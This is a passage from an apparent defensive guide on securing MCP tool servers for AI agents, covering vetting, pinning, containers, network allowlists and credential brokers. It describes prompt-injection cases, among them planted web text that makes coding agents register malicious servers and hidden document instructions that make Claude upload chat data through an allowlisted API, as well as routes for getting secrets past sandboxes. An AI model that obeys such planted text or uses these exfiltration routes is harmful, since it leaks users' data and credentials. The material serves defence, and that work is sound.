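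Large surveys of MCP code also show that warnings are hard to interpret. In *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025), VirusTotal flagged nearly 8% of the servers as possibly malicious, but cautioned that careless code can look like an attack. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, used AI to look for accidental flaws in more than 19,000 server repositories and found that only 4.1% of the flaws the AI identified were exploitable.

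A scanner's warning is therefore a reason to read the code it flags, but the remaining steps are still necessary when the scan finds nothing.

### Step 5: Run it on an isolated machine with no real secrets

The next check is to run the tool where it can do no harm. A virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, works well because the tester can delete it afterward. The machine should have no browser logins, SSH keys, cloud credentials or shared folders. If the tool needs an API key, the tester can create one from a separate account that holds no real data.

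During the test, a network monitor should record the addresses the tool contacts, and a file monitor should record the files it opens. The tester can then check whether the tool's job explains each of them. Fake credential files in the usual places make a search for secrets easier to see. A test like this would have caught MIOU within seconds.

The tester should save the tool list and prompt templates, call every tool many times with realistic input, restart the server, then request the lists again and compare them with the saved copies. This would have exposed the Deadbugz server. The July 2026 specification forbids lists that change in response to tool calls, so any such change is enough to fail the server.

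If a tool sends or stores data, the tester also has to check the outside service's records. For example, the log of sent messages would have revealed postmark-mcp's malicious behavior.

An isolated test can miss code that delays or conceals its activity. The SANDWORM_MODE worm's delay of two days or more would have outlasted a one-day test. MIOU's loader used checks for debugging tools to work out its decryption key, according to ThreatRoundup, so it may not unpack properly while someone is examining it. Some malware runs on only one operating system, so the tester should use the same one as the tool's users. A remote server can treat a tester differently from a customer, and the tester cannot inspect the server's machine.

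### Step 6: Pin what passed

Once a tool has passed review, pinning ensures that users get the version the reviewer tested. The tool's entry in the configuration file should give an exact version number, not only a package name. The libraries it depends on need pinning too, because a package can accept newer releases of them, as agent-framework did. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every library. The host application then has to start the copy installed from that lock file, since a command that downloads the package again may ignore the lock file.

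For code from GitHub, the pin should be a commit hash, which identifies the exact contents of the repository at one moment. Docker (2025) warns against using a tag such as "v1.2" instead, because the repository's owner can delete the tag and recreate it on different code. Skills also need pinning, which the user can do by keeping a reviewed copy of all of a skill's files and turning off automatic updates.

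Pinning would have protected anyone who installed the Paperclip skills before 11 July, provided the pinned copy did not fetch anything else from the attacker's repository. Pinning does not cover code that the pinned program downloads as it runs. The command in the Paperclip setup document fetched its program from the attacker's server each time it ran, so the attacker could replace the program without changing the document.

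A fingerprint can pin a remote server's tool descriptions, but the operator can still change the code or lose the address to somebody else. OX Security found six listed servers whose domains had expired and could be bought by anyone.

A pinned tool does not receive security fixes, so a user who pins one and forgets about it ends up with the kind of outdated server that Zorz describes.

### Step 7: Review every update

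When a tool is updated, most of its code usually stays the same, so it is enough for the reviewer to read what changed and repeat the tests. This works best with small updates, because a malicious line is much easier to miss among thousands of changed lines. The version of postmark-mcp that began copying emails added a single line, which a comparison with the previous version would have shown.

Waiting a few days before installing a new release is an easy extra precaution. Researchers caught the malicious agent-framework releases and both Paperclip packages within two hours, so a user who waited until the next day would have avoided all of them. Waiting would have helped less with the malicious skills, which went unnoticed for three weeks. A release that fixes a flaw attackers are already using is an exception, and is worth reviewing and installing at once.

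Island advises keeping a record of each tool's source, commit, version and hash. When researchers publish the names and hashes of malicious packages, the owner can check the record in minutes to see whether any are in use.

### Open registries and curated catalogues

All seven steps could take a skilled reviewer a day or more for one tool, and few individual users will do them. Alternatively, someone else can review each tool once for many people and list it in a catalogue only if it passes.

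Docker runs such a catalogue. It pins each server it builds for the catalogue to a commit, and an automated process checks every night for new code. When the process finds some, it proposes an update, and two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, review the changes for malicious or risky behavior. A critical finding blocks the update. In December 2025, people at Docker still read all the reports and made the final decision.

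Docker assumes that the code under review may try to manipulate the AI reviewers. The reviewers work on a read-only copy in a container with no direct internet access. A separate program adds the API key to their requests to the model provider, so the key never enters the container. Even a manipulated reviewer cannot send out a secret or change the code, although it can still write a favorable report.

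Docker reported that its reviews had found security mistakes but nothing malicious. That could mean that attackers avoid a catalogue that reviews code, or that the reviewers missed something. Docker has not published a test with planted attacks, so it is hard to say how well the reviews work. The company also plans to approve most updates automatically once it has tuned the system. This would remove the human check from those updates, and postmark-mcp turned malicious in an update.

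Curated catalogues have other drawbacks. They offer fewer tools, and updates arrive later because someone has to review them. A reviewer's mistake reaches every user at once, and users who trust the catalogue are less likely to check the tools themselves. Docker's label for servers from known publishers helps against impersonators, but it can also mislead users, since agent-framework came from a known publisher too.

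Open registries let a developer publish a useful tool the same day and let anyone find it. The maintainers of the official registry defend this openness as deliberate and leave stricter moderation to others. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) compares MCP with browser extensions and with npm and PyPI, which also started out open and added signing and publisher checks after attackers abused them. MCP registries may well do the same, but a signature only identifies the publisher, and a malicious release can still carry a valid one, as the hijacked npm release with valid provenance shows.

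A curated catalogue is the better default for tools that will run near real credentials. The 17% figure for early OpenClaw skills shows how bad an unreviewed collection can get, and most people who install from one will not check the tools themselves. An open registry is still useful for finding tools, as long as the user then goes to the publisher's own site and starts from step 1.

A company can build its own catalogue. The official registry does not accept private servers, but it publishes a standard interface that private registries can implement. Host applications that support the interface can then read the company's list directly. The company also needs a rule that employees register only what is on the list, and a quick way to request additions, because people will copy the configuration entry from GitHub if a review takes a month.

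## Limiting what a running tool can read and where it can connect

A tool that passes every check can still become malicious in a later release, and many people will register tools without checking them. Confining the tool limits the damage in both cases. If a weather server runs in a sandbox with no access to the user's files, it can't steal the user's SSH key, even if nobody has noticed its malicious code. MCP does not provide a sandbox, so the user or the host application has to add one.

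### What MCP leaves unconfined

MCP defines the messages that pass between a host application and a server, but it does not control what else the server's process does on the machine. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that the software kit's "stdio transport is not a sandbox." According to the policy, a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and anyone who wants to run a server with fewer privileges must restrict it themselves.

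The protocol's roots feature lets a client give a server a list of the folders that matter for the current work. Model Context Protocol describes the list as "informational guidance", so a server can ignore it and still open any file the user can open. The July 2026 specification deprecated the feature. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) recommends passing folders in tool arguments, resource addresses or the server's configuration instead, but a malicious server can ignore those too.

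### The consent dialog

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* sets rules for host applications that offer one-click installation of local servers. Before connecting a server, the application must show the user the exact command it will run, warn that the command executes code on the user's system, and wait for approval.

The same guidance recommends a sandbox but does not require one. The application "should" start servers with minimal privileges, restrict their access to files and the network, and let users grant more access when a server needs it. A host application can therefore meet every requirement for local servers and still start them with the user's full permissions. In late August 2026, the guidance still referred to the November 2025 specification. The July 2026 specification does not appear to have made a sandbox mandatory, since the Model Context Protocol's list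 of changes includes no such requirement.

The dialog requirement came from Delimarsky's (2025) proposal, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*. Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had such dialogs, but other applications could run an installation command without showing it to the user. Delimarsky acknowledged that users may still approve malicious commands and that attackers can make them look legitimate.

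A command often shows little more than a package name, so the one for postmark-mcp would have looked ordinary. The dialog also doesn't appear when a user pastes an entry into the configuration file, or when malware edits the file, as the SANDWORM_MODE worm did.

### The OX Security dispute

In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that MCP's way of starting local servers is a critical design flaw. The official MCP software kits run whatever command a developer's program gives them. The kit returns a connection if the command starts an MCP server and an error if it doesn't, but the command has already run in either case.

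This is the intended behavior when the developer or user chose the command, but it is dangerous when a stranger can choose the command. OX Security found several products that allowed this. One was LangFlow, an IBM-owned program for building agents through a web page. Anyone who could reach that page could add a local server without logging in, and OX found more than 915 copies of LangFlow exposed to the internet. Another product, Letta, offered only remote servers on its web page, but the program behind the page also accepted local ones. OX ran commands on six companies' live services.

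OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* also describes an attack through coding assistants. In Windsurf, text planted on a web page could make the agent add a malicious server to its configuration file, and Windsurf started the server without the user's approval. Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot required at least one click to allow the edit, though the user might not know what it contained.

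OX puts the exposure at more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Those numbers don't show how many machines an attacker could take over, because downloads include repeat installations and the problem arises only where outsiders can influence the command. The six live services are stronger evidence, as are the ten or more entries the research led to in the public catalogue of software flaws.

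Anthropic called the behavior expected and declined to change the protocol. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic told OX that it rejected the report because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That reason applies to the finding about most coding assistants but not to the LangFlow finding, where the attacker fills in the form and the owner never sees a prompt.

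According to OX, Anthropic also argues more broadly that the launch method is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking the input they pass to it. The MCP project gives a similar reason in its security policy. A client that starts a local server controls that process, and the server can already run code on the machine, so the software development kit does not try to protect the client and server from each other.

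Other developers agreed with Anthropic. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes FastMCP as replying that the transport "spawns a subprocess by design", and LangChain as replying that application authors must check untrusted input. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* says it is fair to hold developers responsible for what they build, but that the number of successful attacks suggests many are failing in that responsibility. SecurityWeek found only one change from Anthropic, new guidance to use these launchers with caution.

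### The test of eleven registries

According to *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, OX also submitted a test server with a harmless payload to 11 MCP registries, and nine of them, including LobeHub and Cursor Directory, published it without a security review. GitHub's registry rejected it, and Cline's did not respond.

One submission to each registry shows that an attacker could get a server listed on most of them with little effort. It can't show how many malicious servers the registries contain or how many people would have installed this one. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* advises companies to keep a list of approved registries and block the others. This reduces the number of unreviewed servers employees come across, but a server from an approved registry still runs without a sandbox unless someone adds one.

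### What a protocol change could prevent

OX suggested that developers list the permitted commands in advance, so that outside input can only choose among them. Developers who don't would have to set a flag acknowledging that arbitrary commands are dangerous.

Either change could have helped in the LangFlow case. Its developers would have had to turn on an option with an alarming name before a web form could start any program, and a reviewer could have found that option by searching the code. Some existing applications would need changes, but this seems worthwhile to prevent such a serious mistake.

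Neither change would stop a user from registering a server that steals secrets, because a malicious package can be launched with the same kind of command as a legitimate one. Flowise, another platform for building agents, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters from the input, but OX got around these restrictions by using an option of npx, one of the permitted commands, to run a different command. Even without that option, npx can download and run a malicious package.

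OX also proposed building a sandbox into the protocol, which would address theft more directly. This is harder to build, because Windows, macOS and Linux have different sandboxing systems and the software kit has no way to determine which folders a server needs. Another proposal is for marketplaces to require each server to declare the files and network addresses it uses. Host applications could turn that declaration into sandbox rules for the user to approve, much as phone users approve an app's access to the camera. Unless something enforces the rules, a malicious server can use files and addresses it didn't declare.

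Some vendors rejected OX's reports because their products already ran the code in a sandbox. OX agreed that the sandbox kept an attacker from reaching other users' data, although the attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic. A sandbox can therefore protect secrets even if the launch method does not change.

### Putting a local server in its own container

A container is a group of processes that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine and gives its own view of files, processes and the network. To run a local server in a container, the user changes the server's configuration entry to start a container program such as Docker instead of npx. Docker starts the server inside the container and passes standard input and output through, so the host application can exchange the same messages with the server as before.

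The container's image, which is the set of files it starts from, should already include the reviewed version of the server and its libraries. Any installation scripts then run during the image build, which should have no access to secrets. The server has to start inside the container, because malware like MIOU acts before the first tool call.

Each server needs its own container. A container normally keeps a server from reading the host application's environment variables through /proc, but two servers in the same container may still be able to read each other's.

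Some Docker options undo this protection. Privileged mode removes most restrictions, and another option lets the container see every process on the machine. Giving a server access to Docker's control socket is just as dangerous, because the server can then start a second container with access to the machine's whole disk.

### Sharing only the necessary folders

A Docker container cannot read the user's folders unless the user shares them. A database or email server usually needs no shared folders, and a file server needs only the current project's folder. Sharing the whole home folder would expose the SSH keys, cloud logins and configuration files that the container is supposed to protect.

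If the agent doesn't need the project's .env file, the user can mount an empty file over it inside the container. The original stays on disk for other programs, but the file server can read only the empty one. Moving the secret out of the project also works.

If the tool only has to read a folder, sharing it as read-only is safer. A malicious tool that can write to the project could add code to a build script or a Git hook (a script that Git runs automatically at certain moments). The developer might then run that code outside the container, with access to every secret on the machine. If the agent has to edit the project, the user can make the .git folder and the MCP configuration file read-only and review changes to build scripts before running them.

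### Passing only the server's own variables

A Docker container starts with only the environment variables that its image and start command supply. It does not inherit the host application's other variables, even when a software library passes them all on. The start command should name each variable the server needs, because passing a whole .env file would also give the container unrelated secrets.

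The server can still read the key that it needs for its own work.

### Restricting the network

By default, a Docker container can make outgoing connections to the internet, so restricting only its file access does not stop the server inside from sending out any secret it holds. A file server can normally run without network access.

A server that calls an outside service should be able to reach only that service. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, recommends the same rule and would extend it to files. The addresses recorded while testing the tool on an isolated machine make a good first allowlist.

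One way to enforce the list is to send all of the server's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays connections only to listed addresses. The network must block every other route out. Many programs read the proxy's address from an environment variable, but malware can ignore the variable and try to connect directly. The proxy should also look up website names for the server, because a server that can reach an ordinary resolver can send secrets out through DNS.

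On a cloud machine, the user also has to block the tool from reaching the metadata service, which gives programs information about the machine and can issue tokens for its cloud identity. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud offer this service at 169.254.169.254. Requests to this address don't go to the internet, so a firewall at the edge of the network won't stop them. If no program needs the machine's cloud identity, removing the identity is safer still.

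### Testing the restrictions

A small test program can show whether the restrictions work. The user runs it in the same container setup as the server and has it:

- open a harmless dummy file in the home folder
- list the names of its environment variables
- list the processes it can see
- connect to a website that is not on the allowlist
- look up an outside website's name through DNS
- contact the metadata address

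The test program should find only the server's own variables and the container's own processes, and every other attempt should fail. The real tool then has to complete an ordinary task under the same restrictions, because users tend to remove a sandbox that breaks their tools.

### Containers, virtual machines and built-in sandboxes

Containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine that runs them, so an attacker who finds a flaw in the kernel may be able to break out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker also has to break through the software that simulates the computer. A virtual machine is therefore the better choice for code the user has reason to distrust, though it uses more memory and takes longer to start. On a Mac, Docker Desktop runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine, but any folder the user shares with a container is still exposed.

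Some people put the whole agent, including its terminal and all its MCP servers, in one virtual machine. This protects everything left outside, but the servers inside can still steal each other's keys. Running each server in its own container inside the virtual machine solves that.

Coding agents also have their own sandboxes, which need less setup. In October 2025, Anthropic added one to Claude Code for the terminal commands the agent ran, though users had to turn it on. By default, those commands could write only to the working folder and had to go through a proxy to reach the internet, but they could read most of the disk. In 2025, OpenAI's Codex also ran commands in a sandbox by default. They could write only to the project and had no network access, but they could read files elsewhere.

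These sandboxes did not automatically cover MCP servers, because the host application starts them separately from the agent's terminal commands. A user could see that the sandbox was on while a local server still ran with full permissions. Anthropic also released its sandbox as a separate open-source program that users can run an MCP server inside.

| Boundary | User files readable by default | Network by default | MCP servers covered |
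| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | All | Open | No |
| Docker container | None, until the user shares a folder | Outgoing connections open | Those started inside it |
| Virtual machine | Usually none, until the user shares a folder | Usually open | Those started inside it |
| Claude Code's sandbox, 2025, once turned on | Most | Through a proxy with a list of permitted sites | Not automatically |
| Codex's sandbox, 2025 | Most | Off | Not automatically |

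Newer versions may differ from the 2025 defaults in the table. Users can check a current version by registering a harmless local server that tries to read a dummy file outside the project and connect to an unlisted site. Running the same test from the agent's terminal would show only whether the sandbox covers terminal commands.

### When a permitted service accepts anyone's uploads

A thief can also get past an allowlist by uploading secrets to their own account on a permitted service other than GitHub. Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this with Claude in October 2025. Claude could run code in a sandbox that, in one setting, connected only to a short list of addresses, mostly package libraries but also Anthropic's own API. Instructions hidden in a document could make Claude save private chat data to a file and upload it through that API with the attacker's key. The file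 then appeared in the attacker's Anthropic account without the sandbox connecting to any forbidden address.

To stop such an upload, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic, read the key or login in each request, and refuse requests that use an account other than the user's. A credential broker, a separate service that adds the right key to approved requests, can also stop the upload if it removes any key the tool has supplied. Microsoft and Google also let a company's proxy mark login requests so that employees can sign in only to approved organizations.

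Removing the service from the tool's allowlist is often simpler. A server that only needs packages, for example, can use a company-run copy of the package library that permits downloads but not uploads. For a code-hosting tool, the proxy can limit uploads to certain repositories, although a thief could still publish a secret if one of them is public. None of these limits stops a tool from stealing data through its own function, as postmark-mcp did.

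### How a remote server can make a client fetch internal addresses

The user can't sandbox a remote server, because it runs on somebody else's machine. Such a server may still be able to reach the user's internal network by getting the host application to make requests for it, an attack called server-side request forgery.

The attack uses the login process. When a remote server requires a login, it tells the client where to find the instructions, and those can point to further addresses. Model Context Protocol describes how a malicious server could exploit this:

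1. The client contacts the server, which asks for a login and gives the cloud metadata service as the address of the instructions.
2. The client fetches that address from inside the user's network, where an outside firewall can't block the request.
3. The metadata service returns a cloud credential, which the client can't interpret as login instructions.
4. The client produces an error that includes part of the response and sends the details to the malicious server.

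The attack can fail at several points. Azure and Google Cloud reject metadata requests without a special header, and the newer version of Amazon's service requires a session token first, so an ordinary fetch would not get a credential from any of them. The client also might not pass the error on. The guidance gives no figure for how many clients are vulnerable.

A laptop usually has no cloud metadata service, but the same method can reach a router's settings page or a database on the user's machine. Some login steps both fetch and send data, so a forged request could change something on an internal service even if the attacker never sees a reply.

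The guidance requires clients that run on servers to consider these risks, but most of the specific defenses are recommendations. Clients should refuse unencrypted web addresses and block private network addresses, including 169.254.169.254. They should apply the same checks to every redirect, since a harmless-looking address can redirect to an internal one. Developers can make an exception for their own machine during testing, but leaving it in place afterward would keep local services exposed.

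An attacker who controls a domain can also change its IP address between the client's check and its request, so the client should connect to the same IP address it checked. The guidance advises against writing custom address checks, because attackers can write an internal address in unusual formats that these checks miss. For host applications on servers, it suggests an outgoing proxy such as Stripe's Smokescreen, which blocks internal destinations.

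Attackers can also trick an MCP server into making such requests. Forkast reports that BlueRock Security scanned more than 7,000 MCP servers and found 36.7% potentially vulnerable. That figure covers flaws in servers and doesn't measure how many clients a malicious server could exploit. The network restrictions above reduce the danger for a local server. Requests from the host application need their own restrictions because they come from outside the server's container.

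### The example workstation with four containers

On the example workstation, each of the four local tools could read all ten credentials. Suppose the developer gives each tool its own container, with only the access that tool needs.

| Tool | Shared folders | Permitted network | Credentials readable before | Credentials readable now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files | The project | None | 10 | 1, the payment key in .env |
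| Code hosting | None | The code-hosting service | 10 | 1, its own token |
| Database | None | The database | 10 | 1, its own password |
| Email | None | The mail service | 10 | 1, its own token |

A hijacked release of any one tool can now read only one credential, and an attacker who took over all four tools could read only four. None of the four processes can read the other six (the model provider's key, the cloud key, the npm token, the SSH key, and the Docker and Azure logins). Covering the .env file would leave the files tool with no credentials to read.

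These counts hold only if the containers work as intended and the files tool can't plant code for the developer to run later. They also cover only the four tools. If the coding agent's own terminal still runs without a sandbox, planted text could make the agent read all ten credentials through it, so the terminal needs similar restrictions.

Even if a sandbox leaves a tool only one credential, such as a code-hosting token, a malicious server can still misuse it through the permitted service without sending it anywhere else. If the token can change every repository the developer owns, so can the server. The sandbox can't reduce what the token allows, so the developer has to replace it with one that has fewer permissions.

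## Giving tools access without giving them lasting secrets

A tool can use a service without holding the key to it. If a malicious code-hosting server has a token in its environment variables, it can send the token to an attacker, who can keep using it long after the developer has deleted the server. A separate program can instead add the token to the server's requests. The server can then still read repositories and push code, but it has no token to send, and its access ends when the developer stops the server.

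Ubl and Arora (2026) make the same distinction in *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*. They write for Vercel, a web-hosting company that sells a program of this kind, and acknowledge that it stops code from copying a secret but not from misusing the secret while the code runs. The common ways to give a tool access differ in how much a compromised tool can do, how long it can do it, and how much work each method requires.

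### A key in a file or a secrets manager

Writing the key in the configuration file takes no extra work, but a compromised tool gets that key and, without a sandbox, every other key in the file. The keys work until someone revokes them, which may never happen. Trail of Bits found long-term keys stored in plaintext files, even with the official GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps servers.

A secrets manager, such as 1Password or AWS Secrets Manager, keeps secrets encrypted and gives them only to people and programs that have logged in. The configuration entry then contains a reference to the key instead of the key itself. When the host application starts the server, a launcher uses the reference to fetch the key and passes it to the new process as an environment variable.

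Storing the key in a secrets manager instead of the configuration file keeps it out of backups and prevents the developer from accidentally publishing it with the file. The tool still receives the same key and can use it for just as long. A second tool running without a sandbox may also get the key from the first tool's environment or through the manager's command-line program. The manager costs money or needs maintenance, and users have to unlock it, but the owner can change a key in one place, and many managers log each retrieval.

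### A key with fewer permissions

Many services let the owner of a key limit what it can do. GitHub's fine-grained tokens, for example, work only on chosen repositories and can allow reading without writing. A compromised tool can still copy a limited key and use it until someone revokes it, but it can do less with that key.

Limiting a key's permissions takes time, because someone has to work out which ones the tool needs. A key with too few makes the tool fail, often with an unhelpful error, so people tend to grant everything. It is better to start with read access and add permissions when a real task fails.

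Broad tokens are also harder to revoke. According to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, revoking a token with every permission interrupts all the work that depends on it. An owner who only suspects a leak may therefore delay revoking the token.

The tool's functions can be narrower too. Ubl and Arora give the example of an agent that supports one customer, whose lookup tool should work only for that customer. If the tool accepts a customer number as an argument, planted text can make the agent ask for somebody else's data.

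### A token that expires quickly

Suppose a thief copies a 90-day key and a 15-minute token, each halfway through its life, and nobody notices.

- The key lasts 90 × 24 = 2,160 hours, so the thief can use it for another 1,080 hours, or 45 days.
- The token has 7.5 minutes left, or 0.125 hours.

The thief can use the key for 8,640 times as long, but 7.5 minutes is plenty for an automated theft. At 10 MB per second, a program could download 4.5 GB in that time, which is more than the size of most companies' source code.

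The calculation also assumes that the thief gets only one token. A malicious server that keeps running gets a new token every 15 minutes, like any other server, so it would receive 32 in an eight-hour working day and never lose access. The short lifetime helps once the developer removes the server, because the last token stops working within 15 minutes, while a stolen copy of the 90-day key could work for weeks.

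Whatever obtains the new tokens also needs a longer-lasting credential. In OAuth this is usually a refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens. If a compromised tool can read the refresh token, the short life of the access token gives little protection.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens. It also requires authorization servers, which log users in and issue tokens, to rotate the refresh tokens of clients that can't keep a secret, such as desktop programs. Each refresh token then works only once. If a thief uses a copy before the user's client does, the client's next attempt to renew access will fail, which can reveal the theft.

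Running short-lived tokens requires a service that issues them and software that renews them. If renewal breaks, long tasks fail halfway.

### OAuth to a remote server

When a remote MCP server uses OAuth, the login goes as follows:

1. The client contacts the server without a token. The server refuses the request and tells the client which authorization server to use.
2. The client opens the user's browser at that authorization server. The user logs in and approves a list of permissions, which OAuth calls scopes.
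3. The browser brings back a one-time code, and the client exchanges it for an access token.
4. The client sends the token with every request to the MCP server.

The MCP server never receives the user's password or refresh token. A malicious server operator still gets an access token with the permissions the user approved, and a new one each time the client renews it, until the user withdraws approval or removes the server. The last token then works until it expires.

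Those permissions can be broader than the task requires. Under Model Context Protocol's July 2026 rules, a server should state which permissions a request needs. If it doesn't, the client asks for every permission the server lists as supported. A client that later needs more should request the new permissions together with the old ones, to avoid losing access it still needs. The token can therefore become more valuable to a thief over a long task.

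OAuth requires the user to log in occasionally, but the server's developer has to build or rent an authorization server. This may be one reason so few servers offer it. Hyrax (2026) cites an Astrix Security survey in which 8.5% of servers offered OAuth. The share was roughly 30% in the survey of live remote servers, which covered a different set of servers.

### Why MCP ties each token to one server

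Suppose a company uses one login service for both its own code-hosting server and an outside weather server. When an employee logs in to the weather server, its operator receives a token. If the code-hosting server accepted any token from that login service, the weather operator could use the employee's token to read the company's code.

MCP prevents a token issued for one server from being used at another. The client must name the intended server when it requests a token, and each server must reject tokens that weren't issued for it. Clients must name the server even if the authorization server doesn't support this feature, in which case the name has no effect.

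MCP also forbids token passthrough, in which a server takes the token it received from the client and forwards it to another service. A server that needs an outside service must get a separate token from that service's authorization server. Model Context Protocol gives several reasons:

- Limits on the number or kind of requests may depend on whom a token was meant for, and forwarding can bypass them.
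- The outside service's logs may show the wrong source for a request, which makes a theft harder to investigate.
- A thief could send a stolen token through a server that doesn't check it and use that server to get data out.
- If several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one can get into the others.

These rules limit where a token works, but they don't stop a malicious server from misusing its own token at the service it was issued for. A server that follows the rule against passthrough also holds a second token, for the outside service, which the user can't inspect.

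### What the July 2026 revision changed

The requirement to bind each token to one server predates the July 2026 specification. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* dates it to the June 2025 revision. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six changes to authorization in the July release and describes them as refinements of established OAuth practice.

One of the six addresses mix-up attacks. An MCP client deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one of them may try to make the client send it a login code that an honest server issued. Clients must now record which server they expect an answer from and, if the answer names its issuer, compare the two before sending the code anywhere. This protection is incomplete because servers "should" include their name but don't have to. If an honest server leaves its name out and has not announced that it includes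 it, the client continues without the check. A later revision will probably make the name mandatory.

Another change covers the credentials that identify the client program itself, which clients must store separately for each authorization server and never reuse with a different one. The other four changes clarify how a client finds the right authorization server, declares whether it is a web or desktop program, asks for refresh tokens, and keeps its earlier permissions when it requests more.

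The release also deprecated the older method of automatic client registration, according to Model Context Protocol. Clients should now publish a description of themselves at a web address they control. This proves who controls the address, but not which program on the user's computer is waiting for the login code. A compromised local server could open a login page in a trusted client's name and receive the code if the user approves. Authorization servers should warn users when a login redirects to the user's own computer, but the page would still show the trusted client's name.

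None of this applies to local servers that communicate over stdio, which take their credentials from the environment. A credential broker is the main way to avoid giving these servers the key.

### How a credential broker works

Suppose the developer's code-hosting tool runs in its own container and wants to list the open issues in a repository.

1. The developer stores the real token with the broker, outside the container, together with rules for its use.
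2. The container starts with a placeholder in the environment variable where the tool expects its token.
3. The tool writes an ordinary request and puts the placeholder in a header, the part of a web request that usually carries login details.
4. The container's network delivers the request to the broker, which decrypts it.
5. The broker checks the destination and the action. The rules might permit only read requests, to the code-hosting service, for one repository.
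6. If the request passes, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real token, encrypts the request again and forwards it.
7. The service replies, and the broker returns the answer to the tool.

If the tool sends the placeholder to an attacker's machine, the broker either blocks the connection or lets through a string that is useless anywhere else.

Most of the work comes from decrypting the request in step 4, which requires the container to trust the broker's certificate. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends this kind of broker but warns that some programs ignore the usual proxy settings, including the built-in fetch function of Node.js, which runs many MCP servers. The owner can instead redirect all traffic at the network level. Anthropic also describes an alternative that needs no decryption, in which the tool asks a service outside the sandbox to make the whole request.

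Some logins contain nothing for a broker to replace. For example, a PostgreSQL client normally proves that it knows the password without sending it. The open-source broker *sproxy* (secure proxy) handles this by acting as the database. The tool logs in to sproxy with a token that lasts for one session, and sproxy connects to the actual database with the real password.

### What existing brokers leave open

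Several agent platforms now include a broker, and their documentation shows how much depends on the settings.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes vaults, which give an agent's sandbox a placeholder instead of the real key. A broker adds the key only to requests for approved domains. The owner can also choose an "unrestricted" setting, under which the broker adds the key to requests for any host that the sandbox's network policy permits. Anthropic states that this policy is then the only limit on where the secret can go. If the policy permits the whole internet, a malicious tool can send the placeholder to its author's machine, and the broker will replace it with the real key. The "limited" setting, which uses a list of hosts, prevents this.

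Pluto Security, which examined the platform from outside, found that vault secrets never entered the sandbox and rated this the platform's strongest security property. It also found that the list of permitted network addresses contained six hosts the user had not added, including an error-reporting service.

**Which actions the key permits.** *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) explains that Vercel's broker can check a request's path, method and other details before it adds a key. These checks are optional, and the sample policy names only a host, so the broker would add the key to every request to that host. The GitHub example from Cloudflare (2026) also checks only the host, but Cloudflare's rules are ordinary program code, so the developer can add any check.

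Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a broker that adds secrets only to HTTPS requests from agents in Docker's sandboxes. E2B's *Injecting secrets into requests* sets the same condition for E2B's sandboxes. This limit is sensible because sending a real key over unencrypted HTTP would expose it to anyone on the network. Docker's broker also replaces the placeholders of custom secrets only in headers, so a service that expects its key in the request body won't work.

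A service may repeat the key in its reply, for example in an error message that quotes the request. Docker's broker searches replies for custom secrets it has inserted and masks them. It recognizes some common encodings, but Docker warns that it may miss a secret that the service splits up or changes in another way.

**Secrets that still enter the sandbox.** One Docker setting passes a real OAuth token to the agent. NVIDIA says its OpenShell system keeps the key for model requests outside the sandbox but puts environment variables for services such as GitHub and GitLab inside it. Users should check whether those variables contain working keys.

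**Who can reach the broker's own store**

Docker keeps secrets in the operating system's keychain, but on Linux machines without one it falls back to an ordinary file. Anthropic's vaults never show a secret after the owner enters it. However, Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warns that anyone with an API key for the same workspace can start a session that uses the vault's credentials, so an attacker who steals that one key can use every credential in the workspace's vaults.

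A broker can also run on a developer's own computer. Infisical, which makes a secrets manager, offers one that starts Claude Code or Codex and holds the real secrets in its own memory. Its documentation includes a test command that contains only a placeholder, yet GitHub still accepts the request as the user's. The agent needs a sandbox here too, because a tool running unrestricted under the user's account may be able to use the broker's saved login to fetch the secrets itself.

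### The options side by side

| Way to give access | What a compromised tool gains | For how long | What it costs to run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key in a configuration file | The key and, without a sandbox, every other key in the file | Until someone revokes it | Nothing |
| Key from a secrets manager at launch | The key | Until someone revokes it | A manager to run or pay for, and an extra login |
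| Narrowly scoped key | A key that permits less | Until someone revokes it | Time to work out the permissions |
| Short-lived token | A token, and a new one at each renewal | While the tool runs, plus the rest of the last token's life | A service that issues tokens and software that renews them |
| OAuth to a remote server | A token with the permissions the user approved | Until the user withdraws approval or removes the server, plus the rest of the last token's life | Occasional logins for the user, an authorization server for the developer |
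| Credential broker | Use of the service within the broker's rules, but no key | While the tool runs | A broker, its certificates, and rules for each service |

These methods work well together. A mistake in a broker's rules does less harm if the broker holds a read-only token. For someone with a few local tools, scoped keys are the best place to start because they need no new software. A broker is worth setting up for keys that can move money, publish packages or change production systems.

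### Hosted servers that hold many users' keys

A company that hosts MCP servers saves its users from running third-party code on their own machines, but it also collects their keys in one place. In October 2025, GitGuardian disclosed a flaw in Smithery, a registry that hosts many of the servers it lists.

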